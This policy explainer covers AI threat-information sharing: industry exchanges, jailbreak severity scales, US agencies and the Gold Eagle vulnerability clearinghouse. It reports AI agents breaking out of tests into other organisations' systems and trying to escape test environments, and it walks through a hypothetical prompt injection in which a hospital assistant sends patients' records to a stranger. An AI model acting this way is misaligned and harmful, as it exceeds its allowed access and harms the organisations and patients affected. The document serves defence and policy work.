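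Most partners in MITRE's scheme are security firms and companies that use AI, such as JPMorgan Chase and HCA Healthcare. Microsoft is the only one of the Forum's six members named as a partner. MITRE is therefore better placed to learn how attackers target AI systems in banks and hospitals, while the Forum should hear more about weaknesses in the models themselves.

It is hard to tell how much organisations use the scheme. *Secure AI* (2025), that year's plan from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre behind the scheme, listed faster incident sharing as one of four aims. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* reported more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies in the catalogue, along with its first rapid report on a new incident, but did not give the number of incidents organisations had submitted.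 The catalogue can also grow from published research and red-team exercises, so its size is not a good measure of sharing.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would put much more pressure on its members to report. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started in July 2026, proposed it on 4 August, after the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face (one of the victims) drafted the proposal.

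Members would have to report an incident if, for example, an AI system got into someone else's computers without permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the proposed timetable:

1. The member warns affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours tells customers whose data it has credible reason to think was exposed.
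2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary account within 30 days, where security and the law allow.
4. It explains what it has repaired within 90 days.

The Forum has warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. SAFE's timetable mostly avoids this problem because the facts are due first and the repairs later. Members would also have to keep the AI agent's prompts and a record of its actions, which Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. A company would have to report an incident even if the model had mistaken the real environment for a simulation.

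Near misses may be the most valuable information for AI companies to share. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, the public normally never hears about it, but another company that runs similar tests would want to know. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that an agent's bad behaviour often leaves no software flaw to patch or list in a public database (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

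The biggest weakness is the alliance's membership. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents, had not joined when the alliance made the proposal. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports in its headline that Google was also absent from the launch. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but the companies with the most to disclose were not members. SAFE also offers no formal safe harbour, so a company that reports an embarrassing incident could hand evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

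The alliance has since tried to become more neutral. Just over a month after the launch, Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. That might make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to join. SAFE was still only a plan when the alliance moved.

| Channel | Who sends warnings | Who receives them | What protects the sender |
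|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Other members | Confidentiality and limits on use |
| Public threat reports | The company that caught the attacker | Everyone, including attackers | The company chooses what to publish |
| MITRE's scheme | Anyone | Approved organisations; some cases become public | Anonymity |
| SAFE (proposed) | Its members | SAFE and affected organisations, then often the public | Confidential first report, but no safe harbour |

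### Agreeing how serious a jailbreak is

A warning is also more useful if the receiver can tell how urgent it is. Developers and the people who report flaws to them have often disagreed about urgency. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he describes companies that listen to a report but dispute its severity, set their own timetable for a fix and do not promise to act.

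In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

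*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed its own rating system in November, and compares it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. If members adopt the system, Alder could send Birch a jailbreak with a rating that both companies understand, and Birch would know whether its engineers should respond immediately or could wait until Monday.

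## How does the US government exchange threat information about AI?

An AI developer and an intelligence agency can each hold part of the information needed to warn the target of an attack. For example, a developer might notice a customer using its model to map a water company's computer network. The developer can see what the customer typed, but not who the customer really is. The NSA may know that the customer's server belongs to a foreign intelligence service, but not that the service has become interested in water companies. The water company knows none of this. The Frontier Model Forum could pass the developer's information to five competitors, but it could not supply the NSA's information, and it has no regular dealings with water companies.

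The US government has built or planned several channels to pool threat information about AI. They belong to different agencies, and officials, companies and outside experts disagree about who should lead.

### CISA's playbook

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership formed in 2021 in which technology and security companies work with federal agencies and foreign governments. In January 2025, CISA published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which covers how partners can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections they have when they do, and what CISA does with the information. CISA tested the ideas in 2024 in two exercises with AI specialists from government and industry.

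Imagine a hospital group whose AI scheduling assistant reads a booking email, obeys an instruction planted in it and sends patients' records to a stranger. A report of the attack would travel roughly like this:

1. The group's security team tells the JCDC what happened, which model and software the attack affected, what traces the attacker left and what the team has done so far. It leaves out the patients' details.
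2. The team marks the report with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard way to limit how far information may travel. Red restricts a report to the people who receive it, amber to their organisations and any clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. "Clear" allows anyone to publish it.
3. CISA's analysts check the report, compare it with others and with what other agencies know, and go back to the hospital group with questions.
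4. CISA contacts the assistant's maker, so that it can prepare a fix.
5. CISA warns its partners as far as the colour allows. If the hospital group agrees to wider release, CISA publishes an advisory that describes the attack and the defences against it without naming the victim.

The fourth step is especially useful for AI because the hospital group cannot retrain the model inside its assistant and may not know which company trained it.

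The steps after the first two depend on CISA having enough skilled staff. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand employees had left the agency by June 2026, including many key experts in areas such as AI security. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, puts the loss at roughly a third of the workforce and reports that the agency has also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators.

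In May an industry source told Axios that the cuts, and doubts about the agency's future, had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The source added that CISA's remaining employees seemed less free than before to work with industry or coordinate with other agencies. This is one anonymous person's view, but it is what one would expect after such large cuts. These partnerships rely on personal contacts, such as a bank's security manager knowing which analyst to call, and the playbook's email address is a poor substitute.

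CISA's leaders dispute that the agency is too weak for the job. After President Trump signed Order 14409 in June, Nick Andersen, the acting director, said CISA was ready to play a leading role in carrying it out. Under the order, the government would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA would then be supplying defences as well as warnings, with fewer staff than before.

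### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre is part of the NSA's office for working with private companies. It works with AI developers, defence contractors, universities, other agencies and allied governments to help them protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and manipulation.

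The centre's most visible product is written guidance. In April 2024 it published advice on running AI systems built by someone else, together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice included protecting a model's weights from theft and keeping records of its inputs and outputs. A later guide covered protecting the data used to train AI systems, which an attacker might poison.

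Guidance of this sort reaches everyone but takes months to write, so the NSA has to talk to a particular company privately to warn it about an attack happening today. The agency can draw on foreign intelligence that no company has, but it first has to remove anything that would reveal how it got the information. It might therefore tell a company to block certain addresses without saying why. Since these exchanges are private, outsiders have little evidence of how often they happen or whether they help.

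Since June 2026, the NSA's director has also decided which models count as covered frontier models. A developer that tells the NSA about a surprising new hacking ability is therefore informing an agency that may designate its model as covered. The formal consequences are limited because submitting a model is voluntary, but the export restriction on Anthropic's models may still make developers cautious about what they tell the NSA.

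### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Department of Homeland Security (CISA's parent department), CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an ISAC for AI. The AI-ISAC was supposed to share AI threat intelligence across all critical infrastructure sectors.

In an ordinary ISAC, a member that suffers an attack reports it to the centre's analysts, who remove the victim's name and alert the other members. The analysts also pass on government warnings. An AI-ISAC would probably work similarly, but with a more varied membership. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies share threat information and brief the government, which could then quickly alert businesses to new phishing methods, malware that acts on its own, or flaws in AI models.

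The Frontier Model Forum already shares some threat information, but only among six developers. If a hospital's AI assistant has a flaw that comes from the underlying model, the developer's competitors may learn of it through the Forum while other hospitals do not. An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) could include both developers and hospitals.

Six months after the plan, the government had not decided how to set up the centre. Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters on 3 February 2026 that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that they had "a couple of different options" to consider. He said he knew of no completion date and described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

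He did not describe the options publicly, but some of the difficult choices are easy to guess. One is whether members should mainly be AI developers or companies that use AI. A developer will say less about a jailbreak in front of thousands of customers. Another is who pays. Most ISACs rely on membership fees, which large banks can afford more easily than small water companies. Federal money is not always dependable either. CISA stopped funding the centre for state and local governments in September 2025, and the centre had to start charging members.

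Andersen argued for taking time over the AI-ISAC because a good one would keep the industry from later feeling it needed "a separate, parallel group". Six months afterwards, Nvidia's alliance proposed the SAFE exchange, which looks very much like one.

The AI-ISAC had probably still not opened by mid-November. The White House task force met then to discuss how developers and infrastructure operators should share information about attacks, and the account Reuters published did not mention the centre. Gold Eagle, which opened in July, can tell a hospital about a security flaw in its scheduling software. The AI-ISAC was meant for something closer to warning the hospital that criminals have started hijacking scheduling assistants.

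### The end of CIPAC

Companies and officials also need a way to plan together outside emergencies. From 2006 they could use the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework run by the Department of Homeland Security. Federal law normally requires committees that advise the government to hold open meetings and make their papers public, but meetings under CIPAC were exempt. Power companies could therefore tell officials about a weak point in the grid without revealing it to attackers.

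The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, along with other advisory bodies. Companies could still talk to officials individually, and the ISACs kept operating, but joint meetings lost the legal framework that had kept them private. Some companies then became more cautious about taking part.

CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, should restore a protected setting for such meetings and make it more flexible. In February 2026, while CISA was developing the replacement, Andersen pointed out that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. He said the new framework would let CISA convene working groups on particular subjects, such as undersea cables or operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps), and hear from infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old one.

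Working groups organised by subject would suit AI well, because the same hijacking method might work on assistants in hospitals, banks and airlines. Under a system organised by sector, those industries would discuss it separately. But ANCHOR-CI is mainly for agreeing on plans and priorities, so a bank under attack would still need CISA or its own ISAC.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the White House task force on 4 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four leaders:

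- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

The four report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of them runs an agency whose main job is defending civilian networks. But Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is involved through a working group he leads with Clayton, so a senior official does represent civilian cybersecurity.

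The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold reported that this started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. The window ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

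*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had already told AI companies that slow notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". However, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and the task force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

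The administration still has some means of backing up the warning. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company that misleads its customers about security, and the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly the administration can restrict a model. Companies may find these powers harder to predict than a reporting law, which would at least specify what to report, to whom and by when.

### What the September accord does for sharing

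Clayton and Cairncross's working group deals with the September accord, in which six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. The controls are also meant to stop models hacking into systems in unintended ways.

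All four layers move information up through a company to its board, and none sends it to the government or to another company. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. Those meetings could lead to sharing, but the commitment is much looser than the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement on flaws, threats and capabilities.

The two groups also have different members. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and are among the accord's six signatories. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign, while xAI and Nvidia signed but are not in the Forum. A government that relied on either group alone would miss important companies.

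President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). For threat sharing, Amodei's description is more accurate, because a company could carry out all four layers perfectly without ever warning anyone outside the company.

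*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows this model well from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry. FINRA has this power because the law generally requires firms to join before they can deal with the public as brokers. Without a similar law, an AI equivalent would have trouble disciplining a developer that left.

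### The planned early-warning system

Michael has the task that matters most for threat sharing, which is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, he reported progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to the Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

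Late disclosure is a good reason to build a system for exchanging threat information about AI. Reuters notes that OpenAI and other developers often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. By then, other companies may have run similar tests with the same mistake in their setup.

The system's designers will have to decide what is worth reporting. Jailbreaks are so common that a duty to report every one would be useless. Participants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest made more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents, and one official reading them at five minutes each would need about two and a half years of full-time work. A severity scale like the ones Anthropic and the Forum have proposed could help if the government asked for an immediate call about a critical jailbreak and a monthly summary of the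 rest.

They will also have to decide who may see a report. Ferguson helps lead the task force, and his agency, the FTC, can take AI companies to court. A developer that discovers its safeguards have been failing for a month will want to know whether its warning could be used as evidence against it. The Forum has argued that companies share less when sharing gets them into trouble with regulators, and this would be a direct example. The administration could separate threat-sharing from enforcement, for instance by having Michael's staff receive the warnings under a rule against passing them to the FTC except in cases of fraud.

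So far the task force seems to have given more thought to infrastructure operators than to developers. In November it discussed the operators' fear of legal consequences. The statement Reuters reported did not mention similar protection for developers, though the 2015 law covers some of their sharing while it remains in force.

It is also unclear what developers would get in return. If warnings go only to the government, the system is what the Forum calls incident reporting, and companies have little reason to share more than they must. If officials reply with intelligence about who is behind an attack, developers gain information they cannot get from their competitors.

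| Channel | Who runs it | What companies send | What they get back | State of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | CISA | Reports of attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Warnings, help and public advisories | Published in January 2025; CISA has since lost many staff |
| AI Security Center | NSA | Information about threats, especially to national security systems | Guidance and private warnings | Announced in 2023; publishes guidance |
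| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | Threat intelligence about AI | Alerts from other members and the government | No launch date in February 2026; probably not open by mid-November |
| ANCHOR-CI | Homeland Security | Infrastructure operators' concerns and advice | A protected place to plan with officials | Successor to CIPAC, which ended in March 2025 |
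| Early-warning system | Emil Michael, for the White House task force | Warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Not yet clear | In development in November 2026 |

### Should the government use what already exists?

The IT-ISAC, through which technology companies have exchanged threat intelligence for more than two decades, favours using existing centres instead of creating a new one for AI. It has an obvious interest in this outcome, but its case is good. Trust between competitors takes years to build, and a new centre would start with none. Many companies that develop or sell AI already belong to existing centres. A bank that has to watch its own sector's ISAC, an AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle and CISA may miss an important message.

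Existing centres are less well suited to sharing some information, such as jailbreaks. Much of what they exchange is indicators that security software can use automatically, such as an attacker's internet address. Only the model's developer can do much about a jailbreak, and sending the details to hundreds of banks would mostly increase the risk of a leak. The existing centres could therefore work well for telling banks how criminals hijack AI agents, while jailbreaks are shared only within a smaller group such as the Forum.

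Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, wants an AI threat fusion centre. In a fusion centre, analysts from different agencies work together and can see one another's information. The United States created the National Counterterrorism Center on this principle after investigators found that agencies had failed to combine the separate pieces of intelligence they held about the September 11 attackers.

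A fusion centre is the best answer to the water company's problem at the start of this section, because it would combine the developer's half of the warning with the NSA's. It would also suit biological threats, where a public health expert may be needed to recognise the significance of a worrying chatbot conversation. But when a centre holds a lot of classified information, its warnings can easily fail to reach the people who need them. Few people at a small water company have a security clearance, so another organisation would still have to turn the centre's findings into advice they could use.

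### Should CISA lead?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of it. The government recognises 16 such sectors, each with a lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation would give the AI industry access to federal services, tools and resources. The aim is to protect models and data centres from attacks whose effects could spread to other industries. For example, if thousands of companies rely on one model, an attacker who shut it down could disrupt all of them at once.

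CISA is already the lead agency for the information technology sector, which arguably includes many AI companies. A new designation would make its responsibility for them explicit and might help it win money from Congress, but would not by itself replace the AI specialists who have left.

CISA's absence from the White House task force also worries the experts who spoke to Geller. The agency already had a secondary role in the spring, two people familiar with the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models told Axios, although Andersen joined early calls led by the National Cyber Director's office.

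The administration presents the task force as a coordinator for the whole government, and President Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI as well as protect Americans' interests. He has also promised not to "stifle" the technology, which helps explain why he asked companies to police themselves before he asked an agency to do it. Since 2025 the administration has argued that CISA strayed from its core mission, notably by working on disinformation, and that a smaller CISA should concentrate on defending networks. In August Andersen told the Black Hat security conference that the agency was being ruthless about its priorities, McKay reports.

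The case for a coordinator close to the president is fairly strong. AI threats involve the Pentagon, the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and CISA cannot give orders to any of the other departments. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, so he is well placed to push them to declassify a warning quickly. But putting someone above CISA doesn't require leaving it out, and a task force on AI-powered hacking would seem to need an agency that concentrates on defending networks.

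Order 14409 gave the Treasury leading roles in Gold Eagle and in the framework for testing models. As horizonlaunchpad notes in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, this goes beyond the department's historic scope, and the department is relatively new to AI. It knows banks very well, but rural hospitals and water companies have much less reason to have a contact there.

CISA's position could change again soon. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, as the agency's director, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November. Five days later, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum in American cybersecurity.

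Much of the dispute would be easier to resolve if the work were split between several bodies. Developers need a small, discreet place to report a dangerous jailbreak or a runaway agent, which Michael's system or a fusion centre could provide. Thousands of infrastructure operators need short, usable warnings from people they already know, which is work for CISA and the ISACs. The administration has put most of its recent effort into the reporting channel for developers. Unless it also rebuilds the warning system for operators, a developer's warning could reach the White House within an hour without reaching operators such as water companies.

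## How does the federal clearinghouse handle software flaws that AI finds?

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws in ordinary software, such as browsers and billing systems, and tries to get the dangerous ones fixed first. The Trump administration set it up in the summer of 2026 because AI models had begun finding flaws faster than the people who maintain the software could check and fix them.

By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

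VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. Probably the best argument for a clearinghouse is that attackers ignore the great majority of flaws, so a company with time to fix only ten gains a lot from knowing which ten matter.

Much of the extra work falls on volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. They told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate, had overwhelmed them. Several companies may scan the same popular program with the same model, so a maintainer can receive five reports of the same flaw. Attackers can use AI to turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security firm Mandiant calculated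 in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop.

### What the order created

Section 2(d) of Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators who volunteered to help. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has to divide up the scanning of software so that people do not search the same code twice. It also has to find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The order's provisions on testing models before release are separate.

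The administration announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it was already working. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The White House said it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it has no new power to make anyone take part, and apparently no new money.

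A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The administration had restricted Mythos only a month earlier. Anthropic had agreed to take part in the clearinghouse. SecurityWeek noted that the White House announcement did not name the other companies or explain how Gold Eagle ranks flaws.

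On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool that, confusingly, has the same name as the whole programme, Gold Eagle. CISA's fact sheet describes it as "a software capability" that takes in AI-generated reports, helps to validate them and removes duplicates. The tool does only the early part of the work that section 2(d) describes. Officials have published much less about how they divide up scanning or distribute patches.

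### VINCE, "VINTS" and VINCE-NT

After a report passes through the tool, CISA handles the case in another system, where the person who found the flaw, the software's maker and CISA's staff can exchange information privately. Until September, that system was the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle flaws, had run VINCE since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship.

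The Record and CyberScoop both called the system "VINTS" in July, although the full name they printed abbreviates to VINCE. The two words sound the same, so the reporters probably misheard the name on a press call. The platform was six years old, although CyberScoop described it as new.

CISA replaced the previous system with VINCE-NT ("New Technology") on 17 September. CISA now hosts and manages the system itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). VINCE-NT automates some of the work of publishing advisories and better supports cases that involve many parties, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). Such cases are common because a flaw in one widely used component can affect dozens of companies' products. CISA planned to move open cases to VINCE-NT over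 several weeks and leave closed ones on the old system.

The August tool opened its cases in VINCE, so it presumably now opens them in VINCE-NT. CISA did not intend the tool to replace ordinary reporting, and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), quotes its instruction to continue using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". A researcher who has found one flaw by hand would therefore report it through VINCE-NT, while a company whose AI has found 800 would use Gold Eagle. A company under attack should use neither, because incident reports go through other channels.

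### What happens to one report

Suppose a security company's AI model finds a flaw in a free software component that reads PDF invoices. A criminal could send an invoice that takes over any computer that opens it, and a hospital's billing software contains the component. Officials have not published a full procedure for Gold Eagle, but their descriptions and CISA's older practice suggest this sequence:

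1. The security company submits the flaw to Gold Eagle along with its other findings.
2. The tool looks for duplicates. If two other companies have reported the same flaw, the three reports should become one. CISA's analysts already checked new reports against public lists of flaws and their own old cases, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).
3. The tool helps staff check whether the flaw is real. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE-NT.
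4. Staff decide how urgent it is. CISA tells federal agencies to set priorities by demonstrable risk and by whether attackers can exploit a flaw, so a booby-trapped invoice would probably rank high.
5. A CISA analyst puts the security company in touch with the component's maintainer and asks the maintainer to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.
6. The maintainer writes a patch, perhaps with help from the industry and government engineers who work with Gold Eagle.
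7. CISA publishes an advisory. The maker of the billing software adds the repaired component to its product, and the hospital installs the update.

People who want to stay anonymous have been able to use an email address and username that don't identify them, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which describes the old VINCE.

The seventh step can take the longest. Many commercial products contain open-source code that nobody has documented, so the hospital may not know that it has the faulty component. After the Log4Shell flaw came to light in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. CISA's revised guidance allows from three days for high-risk flaws to 60 days for lower-priority ones, SC Media reports, but a private hospital has no such deadline.

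A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as the case proceeds, because more people learn about it while it still has no patch. In July, officials were still building a system to send details to the people who needed them without leaking them to anyone else.

### How Project Glasswing differs

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to a strong model, Mythos, so they can search for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI has a similar coalition called Daybreak. Glasswing participants can skip most of the steps above when they own the software. A bank, for example, can repair a flaw in its own payment system without reporting it to anyone. If the flaw is in an open-source component, the bank still depends on the maintainer, just as Gold Eagle does.

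The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argued in June that Glasswing was a better model than a state clearinghouse. It argued for letting researchers and software makers deal directly with one another under widely accepted norms, and warned that a government body coordinating scans could see companies' proprietary algorithms and model weights. The warning seems overstated for Gold Eagle as it now exists, because the August tool handles reports of flaws and section 2(d) does not require anyone to hand over a model. But the argument for direct contact has some merit, because each extra organisation in the chain adds delay and another place where a secret can leak.

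Glasswing has not solved the problem of getting flaws fixed, however. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

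The ledger is good evidence that finding flaws has outpaced repairing them, at least in the software Anthropic examined. It is weaker evidence that Glasswing has failed, because maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently, and some may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. The totals also give trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. The project would have done far more good than the percentage suggests if the 217 included most of the flaws that criminals would have used, but less if maintainers repaired the easiest ones first.

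A count of fixes in the ledger also can't show how many organisations installed them, or whether attackers would have found the flaws anyway. The count may miss some of Glasswing's benefits, since a company that fixes its own private software has little reason to tell the public.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, which let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

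The security firm Calif had used AI to develop working attacks earlier in the year and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which supports development of the PHP language. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the audits behind the discoveries used models from OpenAI and Google.

But researchers had already found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them then, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. The PHP Foundation, however, said it had found one of the two flaws in 2024 but stalled over the repair, and called the delay "a structural failure", according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. The Foundation now wants companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security.

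In this case, AI's most important contribution may have been to turn old, neglected bugs into usable attacks. This is a problem for any clearinghouse that ranks flaws by how easily attackers can exploit them, because a bug correctly ranked at the bottom in January could belong at the top by June if a better model comes out. Gold Eagle would have to keep rechecking old reports as well as sorting new ones.

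News of the flaws came out before the patches. According to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026).

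Website operators then rushed to install the patches. Many spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked. The maintainers had released fixed versions of PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers were running outdated versions.

Reports of what the attackers did next appear to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes "mass activity" soon after the release. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there was no known mass exploitation. Both can be right, because attackers can try thousands of servers automatically without getting into many of them. Successful attacks on decoys don't show that anyone had broken into real websites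 on a large scale.

Gold Eagle has no publicly known role in handling these flaws. Calif reported its findings directly to the PHP Foundation, as most researchers would, and the Foundation released the patches. Officials may have helped privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

The case still shows where a clearinghouse could be useful. PHP needed engineers who could settle on a repair in 2024, a safe way to warn large hosting companies before the news leaked, and clear instructions for operators on the day. Section 2(d) covers all of this under coordinating repairs and distributing patches, the functions officials have published least about. Removing duplicates, the best-documented function of the August tool, would not have helped much.

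### Can Gold Eagle do the job?

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch doubted that Gold Eagle could coordinate much scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers around the world will scan whatever they like and report to maintainers directly. She thought it more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

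Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the focus on validation was "probably a bit outdated", because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He expected people to turn to the clearinghouse only when a flaw needed national coordination.

Lorenc and others saw more value in telling people what to patch. The government knows things that a maintainer cannot, such as which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into. If the NSA learned that a foreign state was studying water pumps, Gold Eagle could give a modest flaw in pump controllers higher priority without publishing the reason. It could also publicise user-written patches for software versions that the original developers no longer support, which might have helped some of the servers running outdated PHP.

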